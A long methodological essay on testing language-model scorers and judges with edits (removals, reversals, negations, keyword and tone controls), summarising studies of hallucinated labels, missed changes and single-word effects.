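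In another part of the experiment, the models read notes about job applicants and rated them from 1 to 10 for a senior leadership role, "based only on the note". When the note mentioned only hobbies, giving the applicant a famous name raised the average rating by 0.28 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.22 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave nearly everyone a 5. The increases are small, and only Gemini's is well established. Wang and Song explored the data on 300 of the famous people, then fixed their predictions and tested them on the other 695. In that second group, Gemini's increase was 0.30, while GPT's was 0.15 and not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

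Gemini had never given an unsupported occupation, age or country, but its ratings still depended on the name, possibly because the rating scale had no option to abstain. If so, a scorer that answers "cannot determine" when allowed to may still use outside knowledge when it has to give a number, which is another reason to give graded concept scores a separate "not mentioned" option.

Wang and Song tried two safeguards. One added a reminder that the person may share a name with a public figure but is not that figure. The other replaced the name with "[PERSON]". With either safeguard, GPT-5.6 Luna gave no occupations, ages or countries from memory, and its accuracy on texts that stated these attributes stayed at 99% or higher.

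On texts that indicated gender through pronouns, the reminder lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy from 85.9% to 77.7%. Wang and Song attribute this to excessive caution, but more than half of the drop came from wrong answers. Abstentions rose only from 8.0% to 11.2%, so wrong answers must have risen from about 6% to 11%. Masking the name raised the accuracy to 100%, presumably because the model then had only the pronouns to go by.

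The reminder also works partly by supplying a fact. Telling a model that this Sheryl Crow is not the singer removes the reason to answer "entertainment", but the model may still fill other gaps with other kinds of outside knowledge. In news stories, where the name often does belong to the famous person, the reminder would often be false. Masking names avoids this problem, but it requires software that finds every name, and it doesn't work when the task is to identify the person.

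Masking a name is a counterfactual edit, so comparing the scores with and without the name tests whether it affects them. Wang and Song found that the scores differed on 12.5% of items for GPT-5.6 Luna, 6.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 1.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. This comparison can't detect expectations that don't depend on a name, such as that people who complain about the food usually complain about the service too.

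### Passing reversals and failing removals

If a text says that Sheryl Crow is a singer, a reversal edit makes her a plumber, and a removal edit deletes her occupation. Judging by its results, GPT-5.6 Luna would respond correctly to nearly every reversal but keep the old label after about 17% of removals, so its sensitivity would be close to 1 for reversals and about 0.83 for removals. Pooling many reversals with a few removals would hide this fault, and a test with no removals would miss it.

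A test for hallucinated concepts needs removals, because a reversal leaves an answer in the text for the scorer to find. After a removal, the scorer has to recognise that there is no answer and avoid guessing. Removals are particularly useful when something else in the text points towards the deleted concept. For example, a restaurant review with its complaint about service deleted might still name a restaurant known for its rude waiters. Wang and Song used only short, artificial texts about people and labelled each one once per model, so their results don't show how often a scorer would invent a complaint in such a review.

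### Expectations about the labels themselves

A prior belief is what the scorer expects from its training before it reads the evidence in a text. It can be about what a label means as well as facts about a person. Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues studied this in emotion labelling in *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024), using 886 tweets and 800 Reddit comments. They first prompted the model with a few example texts that had random labels. These examples showed the model the task but not which emotions went with which texts, so the researchers used its answers as an estimate of its prior. They then repeated the task with the correct labels and measured whether the new answers were closer to the human labels or to the earlier answers.

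Most of the models gave answers closer to their own earlier ones, and this effect was stronger in larger models. GPT-3.5 did almost no better with correct example labels than with random ones. When Chochlakis and colleagues replaced the example labels with the model's own earlier answers, GPT-3.5's agreement with the labels nearly doubled.

This does not show that the models ignored the texts. The answers used as the prior were responses to the same tweets, so the models may have kept their own reading of each tweet instead of adopting the annotators'. Removing the sadness from a tweet would test more directly whether its sadness score depends on the text. The models are also old, and the comparison used one prompt template and three runs per setting.

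The human labels partly explain why the models seemed to stick to their priors. In a follow-up, *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors* (2024), Chochlakis and colleagues compared the models with individual annotators. The models' priors often matched individuals' labels better than the combined labels, and the closest matches tended to be with annotators who differed from the majority. Combining labels from people who disagree can produce labels that follow no consistent rule, so a model can learn little from them. This explained only part of the gap between the language models and a smaller model trained on the task.

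A newer study, *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), used Reddit posts whose writers had named their own emotions. It masked the emotion words and asked models to fill them in. The models often chose a different emotion from the writer's, although giving the models examples showed promise. But experts preferred the models' choices about half the time, so a label can be a reasonable reading of a post without matching what its writer felt.

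Prior beliefs can also override a written definition. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reassigned the definitions in three codebooks for political texts, so that "rally", for example, might come with the definition of another kind of protest. On news reports of protests, the small open model Mistral-7B followed the labels' original meanings 55.8% of the time and the new definitions 10.8%. It also favoured the original meanings on the other two datasets, by 20.9% to 12.9% and by 30.3% to 3.2%. Training on the task made two small models follow the original meanings more often on all three datasets, but it reliably increased their use of the new definitions in only one of the six model-dataset pairs, by 2 points.

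These reassignments are extreme, and a person told that "rally" means something else might suspect a typing error. But a milder version of the problem is likely in ordinary scoring. If a codebook says that "service" excludes slow delivery, the scorer may still count slow delivery as bad service. Someone testing that scorer should include texts on which the codebook and the everyday meaning disagree. The result also limits what we can conclude from Wang and Song, whose models followed the text when it conflicted with remembered facts. A scorer may still not follow its instructions when they conflict with the usual meaning of a word.

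### Noticing what is missing

Language models may find missing evidence harder to handle than contrary evidence. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. A simple program could solve the task perfectly, since both versions were in the prompt. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly listed items.

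When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code. Marking each gap with a placeholder also raised average scores, from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. Fu and colleagues suggest that deletions are harder to detect because attention, the mechanism by which these models draw on other parts of the input, can select an inserted line but has nothing to select where a line is missing.

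All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the website for AbsenceBench, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, lists none newer among its top scores. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the difficulty persists in a more realistic task, in which language-model judges compared clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. The study used pairs of notes in which one had a single planted error, and measured how often the judge gave that note the lower score, counting ties as half, so that chance is 0.5. Across eight designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content but 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

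Changing the wording or averaging several votes did little to help. Listing the facts in the transcript and checking whether each one was in the note worked better. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that followed the same procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

A concept scorer has an easier job than these judges because its instructions name what to look for, so it doesn't have to discover an unnamed gap. A question such as "Does this review complain about the service?" resembles the individual checks that helped in Fox and colleagues' study. Poor scores on AbsenceBench are therefore only indirect evidence of hallucinated concepts. They fit Wang and Song's finding that silence in the text caused trouble but contradiction did not, though neither study tested whether the two failures have the same cause.

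*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that reasoning models sometimes detected that a question lacked essential information but still gave a definite answer. Additional training raised one Qwen model's abstention rate on such questions from 21.1% to 63.6%, but the model still detected missing information more often than it abstained. The score itself is therefore worth checking even when a scorer's explanation mentions that a review never discusses the service.

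### What an unchanged score implies

When a removal edit leaves a score where it was, the argument that the concept is hallucinated has four premises:

1. The score is meant to describe the text.
2. The edit removed all the evidence for the concept.
3. Nothing else relevant to the score changed.
4. The score did not fall by more than repeat-scoring noise can explain.

If all four are true, the score of the edited text rests on something other than the text's evidence for the concept.

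The second premise fails if the edit leaves some evidence behind, which is common in long documents. When Fox and colleagues tried to delete every trace of a fact from clinical notes, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. The third premise fails if the edit also changes something else that pushes the score back up, for example by making the rest of the review angrier.

The fourth needs a measurement precise enough to detect a fall. Suppose a score from 0 to 10 has a standard deviation of 1 between repeats, and the tester scores each version ten times. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 0.45. If the average falls by 0.3, the 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of about 0.6 to a fall of about 1.2. The data are then compatible with a modest response to the edit, but not with the fall from 8 to 0 that removing the only complaint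 should produce. A score that falls from 8 to 4 has responded to the edit, but the remaining 4 points still have no support in the text.

The conclusion applies only to the edited text. It is tempting to infer that the original score ignored the evidence too, but the scorer may have used the evidence while it was there and fallen back on a guess once it was gone. GPT-5.6 Luna's behaviour fits this description. A reversal edit of the same text helps to distinguish the possibilities. For a yes/no score that correctly found a complaint in the original, the combinations are:

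| After removal | After reversal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to no | Changes to no | The score follows the text |
| Stays at yes | Changes to no | The scorer uses the text if it contains an answer and guesses if it doesn't |
| Stays at yes | Stays at yes | The score doesn't depend on this evidence |
| Changes to no | Stays at yes | The scorer detects the topic but not whether the remark is a complaint |

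Which scores to distrust depends on whether the scorer uses evidence about the service when a review contains it. If it does, and guesses only when that evidence is missing, its scores may be reliable on reviews that discuss the service and unreliable on the rest. If it never uses the evidence, its correct scores on reviews that discuss the service come from luck or some other cue.

### When the user wants to know about the person

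The first premise is the easiest to overlook and the most open to challenge. A hospital predicting readmissions may care much more about whether a patient smokes than whether the note mentions it. A doctor who reads about emphysema in a note that doesn't mention smoking will reasonably suspect that the patient smokes or used to. A scorer that infers the same is using medical knowledge sensibly, and forcing it to answer "not stated" would discard useful information.

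This objection is sound, but it excuses fewer unchanged scores than it might seem to. Suppose that 20% of a hospital's patients smoke, that notes mention smoking for 70% of the smokers, and that they never wrongly describe a non-smoker as a smoker. If a note doesn't mention smoking, and nothing else in it bears on the question, then

P(smokes | not mentioned) = (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.07

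A rational estimate of the probability that the patient smokes is therefore close to 1 when the note mentions smoking and 0.07 when it doesn't. Deleting the mention should still lower the score a lot. The score can rationally stay high only if the rest of the text or general knowledge already makes the concept likely, as when a note mentions emphysema or a text names a famous singer.

The estimate also depends on how complete the notes usually are. If they mentioned smoking for only 10% of smokers, a note that didn't mention it would lower the probability that the patient smokes from 20% to just 18%. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models take completeness into account. They wrote 2,500 pairs of questions that gave the same facts but differed in whether the source was complete. For example, if no title in a conference's full index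 contains a certain phrase, then no paper at the conference has that phrase in its title. If the titles come from the top 20 search results, the correct answer is "unknown".

With a plain prompt, the models often answered "no" when the correct answer was "unknown". Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in 40.8% of such cases, Qwen3.5-9B in 37.2% and Gemma-4-12B in 76.0%. Stating the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced these errors, to 12.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The models still did badly when they had to infer from the type of source that it was incomplete. A scorer that estimates the patient's condition may therefore treat a gap in the note as proof that the patient doesn't smoke, which is the opposite mistake to hallucinating a concept.

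This problem doesn't arise for questions about the text itself, because the text contains all the evidence needed to answer them. If a review contains no complaint about the service, "no" is the correct answer to "does the review complain about the service?", but the lack of a complaint doesn't justify answering "no" to "was the service good enough that the customer had no complaint?"

The best reply to the objection is that the patient's likely condition and the content of the note are different variables, and the scorer's designer has to state which one it measures. If a column headed "smoker" mixes the two, readers can't tell documented facts from guesses. The guesses may also be unevenly distributed. GPT-5.6 Luna filled gaps only for people it recognised, so a dataset built from its labels would make sparse texts about celebrities look more informative than equally sparse texts about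 anyone else.

Leaving the choice to the model is risky because its default may differ from the researcher's choice. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) warns that a model may label text by its own general idea of "protest" instead of the researcher's precise definition. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that the written codebook is part of the measuring instrument, and that a language model has to rely on it more than trained coders do. In one of the paper's examples, coders who had trained together reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43.

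A designer who wants both variables can use one field for whether the note states that the patient smokes and another for the probability that the patient smokes. Testing the first field requires removal edits and evidence from the text, while testing the second requires outside information about real patients, to check that about 7% of those given a probability of 0.07 do smoke. In the invented hospital where notes mention smoking for 70% of smokers, deleting a note's only reference to smoking should change the first field to "not stated" and lower the second to about 0.07.

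## Scores that miss a real change in the text

A scorer can miss a change that the edited text states plainly. If an edit turns "the waiter was sometimes slow" into "the waiter was always slow", a graded score for the service complaint should rise, but an insensitive scorer will give the same score. Chen and colleagues measured this fault most fully in an August 2026 experiment. They tested language-model judges on scientific claims, so their results are indirect evidence about concept scores, but they checked their edits unusually thoroughly.

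### Edits that make a claim too strong

Each target edit was meant to make a claim go beyond its evidence without changing any facts, in one of two ways. Scope edits made the claim cover more cases, for example by replacing "often" with "always". Strength edits made the claim more certain about the same cases, for example by changing "may reduce noise" to "reduces noise". Control edits were meant to change only the surface, such as formatting or clause order.

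One model wrote the edits, a model from a second family checked them, and the seven judges came from neither family. The checks discarded 24.2% of the pairs, mostly because the edit had changed the length too much.

In an earlier version of the test, the checking model decided whether an edit had made a claim too strong. It rejected 12 out of 12 strength edits, each time identifying the change but rating it unimportant. Filtering the edits this way would have kept only changes that a model can already detect, so the judges would have looked more sensitive than they are. Chen and colleagues therefore stopped filtering on the model's judgment but kept recording it. The model detected 24.1% of 957 scope edits and 8.8% of 794 strength edits.

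Three human annotators made the decision instead, each labelling all 478 pairs. They saw the two sentences in random order with the evidence, not knowing which was the original, and chose which sentence, if either, claimed more than the evidence allowed. On average, two annotators agreed on 85.2% of pairs. An edit was kept only if the majority gave the answer it was designed to produce, which left 246 of the 288 target edits and 96 of the 190 control edits. The least successful type of target edit restated a single observation as a general rule, which the annotators judged too strong in only 26 of 45 cases.

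Of the 94 lost control edits, 92 belonged to two types that made sentences longer. Chen and colleagues dropped both types entirely because agreement was below the 75% minimum. It was 68.9% for edits that padded the sentence and 40.4% for edits that elaborated on something the sentence already mentioned.

One cause was the padding the model had added, which included phrases such as "as is often observed", "in practice" and "as is well known". Adding "as is often observed" makes a claim about how often people have observed an effect, even though the phrase looks like filler. In 67.4% of a first batch of 46 edits, the majority thought that one of the two sentences claimed too much. Three revisions of the instructions did not stop the model from adding such phrases. The share fell to 10.9% in a new batch of 46 after a program was used to reject edits containing phrases from a fixed list.

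The annotators still disagreed, now about edits that explained a term, such as changing "aerosols" to "aerosols, the artificially designed particles". One annotator thought the explanation changed the claim in 32 of 46 cases, while the other two almost never thought so, and the codebook didn't settle the question. Someone testing concept scores could have the same problem after changing "the waiter was slow" to "the waiter, who was new, was slow", since some readers would take the addition as an excuse.

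Without these two types, S covers only formatting, register and word order. Earlier studies found that judges also respond to length, so a fuller set of controls would probably have lowered S. R might have fallen too, because some judges would have needed a different cutoff to keep S above the minimum.

### How many changes the judges missed

With a cut for each judge that kept S at 0.90 or above, S averaged 0.945 and R averaged 0.319, so the verdict changed after 5.5% of control edits and 31.9% of target edits. These are the results for each judge:

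| Judge | S | R, all target edits | R, scope | R, strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
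| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |

Even the best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed more than 40% of the changes. Most of its R of 0.561 must be a response to the edits, because noise alone would change its verdicts about as often after control edits, and that happened only 8.3% of the time. Some of its R may still be noise, since it was also the least repeatable judge.

The comparison between judges is uneven because they had to meet a minimum S, not the same S. GLM-4.7 Flash had two usable cuts and ended up at an S of 0.979. With finer grades, it might have reached a higher R at a lower S. This can't explain every low score, since DeepSeek V4 Flash had nine usable cuts and an S of 0.906 but still missed three-quarters of the changes. None of the seven judges was a leading model when the paper appeared, so stronger models may do better.

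Sensitivity also varied by type of edit. The examples in this table are invented:

| Edit | Example | Kind | Number | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifier strengthened | "some bridges" → "all bridges" | scope | 31 | 0.445 |
| Extended to a neighbouring domain | "bridges" → "bridges and ships" | scope | 25 | 0.445 |
| Condition removed | "reduces rust in dry weather" → "reduces rust" | strength | 33 | 0.379 |
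| One observation made a general rule | "reduced rust" → "reduces rust" | scope | 26 | 0.358 |
| Population widened | "steel bridges" → "metal bridges" | scope | 34 | 0.299 |
| Intensifier added | "reduces" → "substantially reduces" | strength | 49 | 0.235 |
| Hedge removed | "may reduce" → "reduces" | strength | 48 | 0.210 |

The judges detected a stronger quantifier more than twice as often as a missing hedge. Overall, R was 0.383 for scope edits and 0.262 for strength edits, a gap of 0.121, and it was higher for scope edits with all seven judges. The gap was 0.125 on the edits that all three annotators agreed on, so unclear edits don't seem to be the cause.

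The gap is well established, but its size is uncertain. Chen and colleagues predicted a gap of 0.33 and said in advance that they would treat anything below 0.10 as a refutation. The estimate is just above that limit, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.052 to 0.189. The scope edits tended to lengthen sentences, while the strength edits tended to shorten them. The gap was 0.073 among edits that shortened the sentence and 0.149 among those that lengthened it. Chen and colleagues argue that length reduces the gap, because the judges gave slightly better grades to longer sentences.

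The results by edit type don't support the researchers' suggestion, made before the experiment, that judges would miss strength edits because a deleted hedge leaves a fluent sentence with no sign that anything is gone. That explanation would fit language models' difficulty with missing text in other tasks. But judges noticed added intensifiers barely more often than deleted hedges, even though an intensifier adds a word to the text, and they noticed deleted conditions more often than either. A different grouping of the seven types, made after the results were in, explained 50% of the variation, compared with 40% for scope and strength.

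### Why agreement with labels can hide the fault

Developers often check a judge by measuring how often it agrees with public labels, such as records of which of two answers is better. Chen and colleagues could predict 67.4% of MT-Bench votes from surface features, the highest figure they found among such label sets. Their surface classifiers got 62.4% right on RewardBench and RewardBench 2, two collections of better and worse answers, and 54.7% on RM-Bench, a similar collection, which is not far above chance. A fifth set, HelpSteer2, rates answers one at a time and has no comparable figure.

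RewardBench limited the length of the better answer to keep judges from succeeding by preferring long answers. In the released data, the better answer was longer in only 40.3% of pairs, so always choosing the shorter one is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench probably did best because it presents its pairs in three different styles, which makes style a poor guide to which answer is better.

Chen and colleagues conclude that such sets are unlikely to reveal low sensitivity, but their percentages only partly support this. A judge that gets 90% of the pairs right does much better than the surface classifiers, so it probably uses some of the content.

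A stronger reason is that these sets don't isolate small changes. Two answers to the same question usually differ in many ways, and a judge can choose the better one after noticing only a few of them. Suppose the right choice depends on a single hedge in 5 of 100 pairs. A judge that never notices hedges but is otherwise perfect will guess on those 5 and still get about 97 or 98 pairs right. None of the five sets records which pairs depend on such a small difference, so a tester can't score them separately.

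### What carries over to concept scores

An R of 0.319 does not estimate how often a scorer will miss a deleted complaint. Judging whether a claim goes too far requires comparing it with its evidence, whereas a complaint about a waiter is stated in the review. Deleting the only complaint also moves the correct score from one end of the scale to the other, while removing a hedge changes a claim only slightly. The closest parallel to removing a hedge is an edit that changes how serious or certain a complaint is, such as replacing "the waiter seemed rude" with "the waiter was rude".

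Chen and colleagues pool the results for their four domains without naming the domains, so a reader can't tell whether the judges did badly in all of them or only in some. The experiment used only English texts. Chen and colleagues state in the abstract that asking a model to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite directions, but they had not yet measured this.

The most important limit of concept scores is that an edit counts as missed if the judge's grade changes without crossing the cutoff. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and planned a test with finer verdicts, but did not run it. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, some language-model evaluators left the score unchanged even when their explanations identified the error.

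### Negation

Adding the word "not" can reverse the correct answer while changing almost none of the text. Denials are common in medical notes, which often list symptoms the patient doesn't have. *ShifaMind* (2026) describes a concept bottleneck model that assigns diagnosis codes to such notes. Its training labels came from keywords, and in a sample of 5,000 notes, rules for detecting negation removed 10.8% of the 137,602 concepts that the keywords alone would have marked as present. Language models can also fail to catch such errors. In *NSIDDx* (2026), a system for suggesting diagnoses, 26 symptoms that a patient had explicitly denied entered the scoring as present.

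Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, studied what happens inside a model when it reads a negation. They wrote 648 pairs of prompts like these, each with a correct one-word ending:

- "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", with the ending "frog"
- "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", with the ending "dog"

The test covered six open base models of about 7 billion parameters, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. A model was accurate on a prompt if it gave that prompt's correct ending a higher probability than the other prompt's correct ending. Accuracy was 92% to 97% on the positive prompts but only 45% to 58% on the negated ones.

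Their second measure asked whether the probabilities moved in the right direction. It compares the ratio

P("dog") / P("frog")

on the two prompts, and counts a success if the ratio is higher when the prompt contains "not". All six models succeeded on 95% to 98% of the pairs. Some invented numbers show how both results can be true. Suppose that a model gives "frog" a probability of 0.60 and "dog" 0.05 on the positive prompt, then 0.30 and 0.20 on the negated one. The ratio has risen from 1/12 to 2/3, so the "not" has had a large effect, but "frog" is still the likelier ending and the answer is wrong.

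The second measure is lenient because it counts any movement in the right direction, however small. But chance would give about 50%, and the pattern held when Zhou and colleagues averaged over several correct endings instead of using one. They traced many of the wrong answers to attention in the models' later layers, which favoured words associated with the topic whether or not the prompt negated it. Disabling that attention raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8% for Llama 3.1, and by at least 7 percentage points for each of the other models. The models had evidently processed the "not", but the association with the topic had a stronger effect on their answers.

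Yoon, Lim and colleagues (October 2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found a similar failure in newer models that do follow instructions. They turned questions from six existing benchmarks into negated ones, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", for a total of 105,048 examples. The questions covered facts, reasoning and images. A model that answered the original question correctly should have changed its answer when the question was negated, but the eight models repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of these cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%.

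A person asked what is not the capital of Spain might suspect a typing error and answer "Madrid" too, so some of these repetitions may be attempts to be helpful. Other results are harder to explain this way. The models repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident in it, and when it was the answer they usually gave to negated questions of the same kind.

Yoon and colleagues also looked inside four of the open models. In Gemma 3 12B, one attention head, a component that draws information from earlier words, normally retrieves the original answer. When the model correctly changed its answer, negation cut this head's attention to the relevant words from 36.3% to 8.6%. When the model wrongly repeated the original answer, attention fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. The researchers then doubled the effect of negation on a selected group of neurons, which changed the answer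 in 41.4% of the failures. As in Zhou and colleagues' models, the model responded to the "not" in these failures, but too weakly to change its output.

Both studies negate a prompt or question, whereas a negation edit changes the text that the scorer reads. The failure may be rarer with negation edits, because a scorer reading "the waiter was not rude" only has to answer "no" and doesn't have to come up with an alternative to rudeness. But the finding about confidence suggests that the failure is more likely when the rest of the review strongly implies a complaint.

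Negation in the scorer's own question causes a separate problem. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models yes/no questions about what follows from statements with words like "probably" and "must". Average accuracy was 52.3% when a question began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", but 33.6% with "not correct" and "not valid". For one model, Gemma 4 12B, it fell from 77.6% to 13.7%. The "not" versions are ambiguous, since "Is it not correct that…?" can invite agreement, and the models had to answer with little or no step-by-step reasoning. Most models also favored either "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. Only 9 of the 29 beat chance both when the right answer was "yes" and when it was "no".

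A scorer with such a preference will have a low R whatever the text contains. One way to detect it is to ask about the concept in both its positive and its negated form. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, did this with moral dilemmas, asking 16 models whether they agreed that someone "should" do something and, separately, that the person "should not". If p₀ and p₁ are the two rates of agreement, a consistent model has

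p₀ + p₁ − 1 = 0

For four small open models, the average was −0.54 because they usually disagreed with both statements. The check is imperfect for moral questions, since a person can coherently think that an act is neither required nor forbidden. It suits concept scores better. A review either complains about the service or doesn't, so a scorer that rejects both "this review complains about the service" and "this review does not complain about the service" has contradicted itself.

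### Graded scores and yes/no labels

In the two studies of negation, the models' probabilities or internal activity often changed when their answers did not. The same can happen with concept scores. If deleting a complaint lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.62, the label is still "yes". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) calls a yes/no verdict a "one-bit degradation" of the probability behind it. The verdict loses most of the information for ranking one text above another.

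A scale with several grades can hide a response in the same way. *TrustJudge* (2025) includes a proof that two different sets of probabilities can produce the same grade. Suppose that a scorer gives grade 4 a probability of 0.6 and grade 5 a probability of 0.4, and that after an edit the remaining 0.4 moves to grade 3. The likeliest grade is 4 in both cases. The expected score, which weights each grade by its probability, shows the difference:

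before the edit: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4

after the edit: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, measured how much this matters when a model judges the work of coding agents. In one example, two agents had each rewritten a slow database query, but only one had properly checked that the new version gave the same results. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the two attempts 100 times:

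| Score used | Better attempt higher | Tie | Worse attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest grade from 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20 grades | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The expected score showed a preference that the likeliest grade usually did not. It also ranked the attempts wrongly 31 times, while the likeliest grade never did. Two expected scores are almost never equal, so a small difference between them may be noise. This single example was chosen to illustrate the problem, but the likeliest grade also produced ties in 26.7% of comparisons across a larger set of coding tasks.

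A tester should therefore record both the graded score and the label. These invented probabilities of "yes", with a cut at 0.5, show what the combination can reveal after an edit that removes the only complaint:

| Before | After | Label | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.04 | changes | The scorer noticed the edit |
| 0.95 | 0.62 | stays at "yes" | The scorer noticed the edit but responded too weakly |
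| 0.95 | 0.94 | stays at "yes" | The scorer missed the edit |
| 0.52 | 0.48 | changes | The score was close to the cut and may have moved by chance |

Judged by the label alone, the second and third rows are the same failure, but they need different repairs. Moving the cut to 0.7 would correct the label in the second row, as long as the scorer's answers to control edits and ordinary reviews remain acceptable at that cut. No sensible cut would help in the third, so the tester has to change the instructions or the model. The last row would count as a success in R even though the scorer barely responded.

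Some commercial models don't return their probabilities. The tester can then score each text many times and use the share of "yes" answers. This works only if the model samples its answers with some randomness. With 20 scorings, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.62 would produce about 19 and 12 "yes" answers. If the model always picks its most likely answer, it would say "yes" all 20 times to both texts, and the tester would miss the change in probability.

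The next model's input determines which of the two records matters more. If that model receives only labels, a fall from 0.95 to 0.62 does not affect its prediction, so for that system the scorer has missed the change. If it receives probabilities, it receives part of the change, but also a score of 0.62 that the edited text does not support.

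## Scores that move with wording, tone or other concepts

A score can also move when it should stay the same. Suppose an edit doesn't change what a review says about the service, yet the score for the service complaint rises. The score may depend on a word that often appears in such complaints, like "rude", on the overall tone of the review, or on another concept that usually goes with service, like the quality of the food.

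Three control edits can tell these causes apart. They all start from "Excellent lobster and decor", which doesn't mention the service, so the correct answer to "does the review complain about the service?" is always "no". The table shows what would happen to the complaint score of each faulty scorer:

| Edit | Responds to "rude" | Responds to tone | Guesses service from food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "A rude joke on the menu made us laugh." | rises | stays or falls | stays |
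| Add "It rained all evening and we missed our train." | stays | rises | stays |
| Change "Excellent lobster" to "Tasteless lobster" and add praise of the view | stays | stays | rises |

The third edit adds praise to balance the tone, and the tester should ask a few readers whether it succeeds. A real scorer may have more than one of these faults.

### Separating a word from its concept

Deleting "but rude waiter" removes the complaint and the word "rude" together, so a scorer that only searches for "rude" passes the test. To separate them, the tester needs four texts, with the word present or absent and the complaint present or absent:

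| | Contains "rude" | Doesn't contain "rude" |
|---|---|---|
| Complains about the service | Excellent lobster, but the waiter was rude to us. | Excellent lobster, but the waiter rolled his eyes at us. |
| Doesn't complain about the service | Excellent lobster, but a man at the next table was rude to us. | Excellent lobster, but a man at the next table rolled his eyes at us. |

Each text has one pleasant remark and one unpleasant one, so the tone is roughly constant. These are the answers that four kinds of scorer would give, with 1 for "complaint":

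| Text | Reads the concept | Reads the keyword | Needs both | Accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude waiter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Waiter who rolls his eyes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rude diner | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Diner who rolls his eyes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let s(w, c) be the score when the word is present (w = 1) or absent (w = 0) and the complaint is present (c = 1) or absent (c = 0). Then

concept effect = ½[s(1,1) − s(1,0)] + ½[s(0,1) − s(0,0)]

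word effect = ½[s(1,1) − s(0,1)] + ½[s(1,0) − s(0,0)]

The concept reader has a concept effect of 1 and a word effect of 0, and the keyword reader has the reverse. A scorer that responds only to tone gives all four texts the same score, so both effects are 0. For each of the last two scorers in the table, both effects are ½, although one misses complaints and the other detects complaints where there are none. All four scores are therefore worth reporting as well as the two effects.

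The word "waiter" appears only in the set's two complaints, so a scorer that flags any review containing "waiter" and something unpleasant would pass. Adding "Excellent lobster, and the waiter apologised for a rude customer" helps, since that text contains "waiter" and "rude" but no complaint about the service. Testers can still only check for keywords that somebody has thought of.

People who test hate speech detectors already use texts like these. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a test set for Southeast Asian languages, includes both hateful and harmless swearing, implied hostility, and harmless sentences with violent words, such as a plea not to stand by while members of a group "are getting murdered".

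### Evidence that single words move scores

There is strong recent evidence of a keyword effect for the word "you". *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared Claude Haiku 5.5's toxicity labels with those of crowd raters on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments the raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged as toxic 12.1% of those with no second-person word and 50.9% of those with four or more. A single rater, judged against the others, flagged 5.9% and 10.0% respectively.

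Comments that say "you" may differ from the rest in other ways, so Yue and Vance also edited comments, replacing "you" with "they" or "them". Haiku considered "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the version with "they". These are the percentages of comments that it flagged:

| Comments | With "you" | With "they" |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 74.0 | 65.1 |
| Clearly non-toxic replies, at least two levels down a thread | 28.4 | 19.5 |

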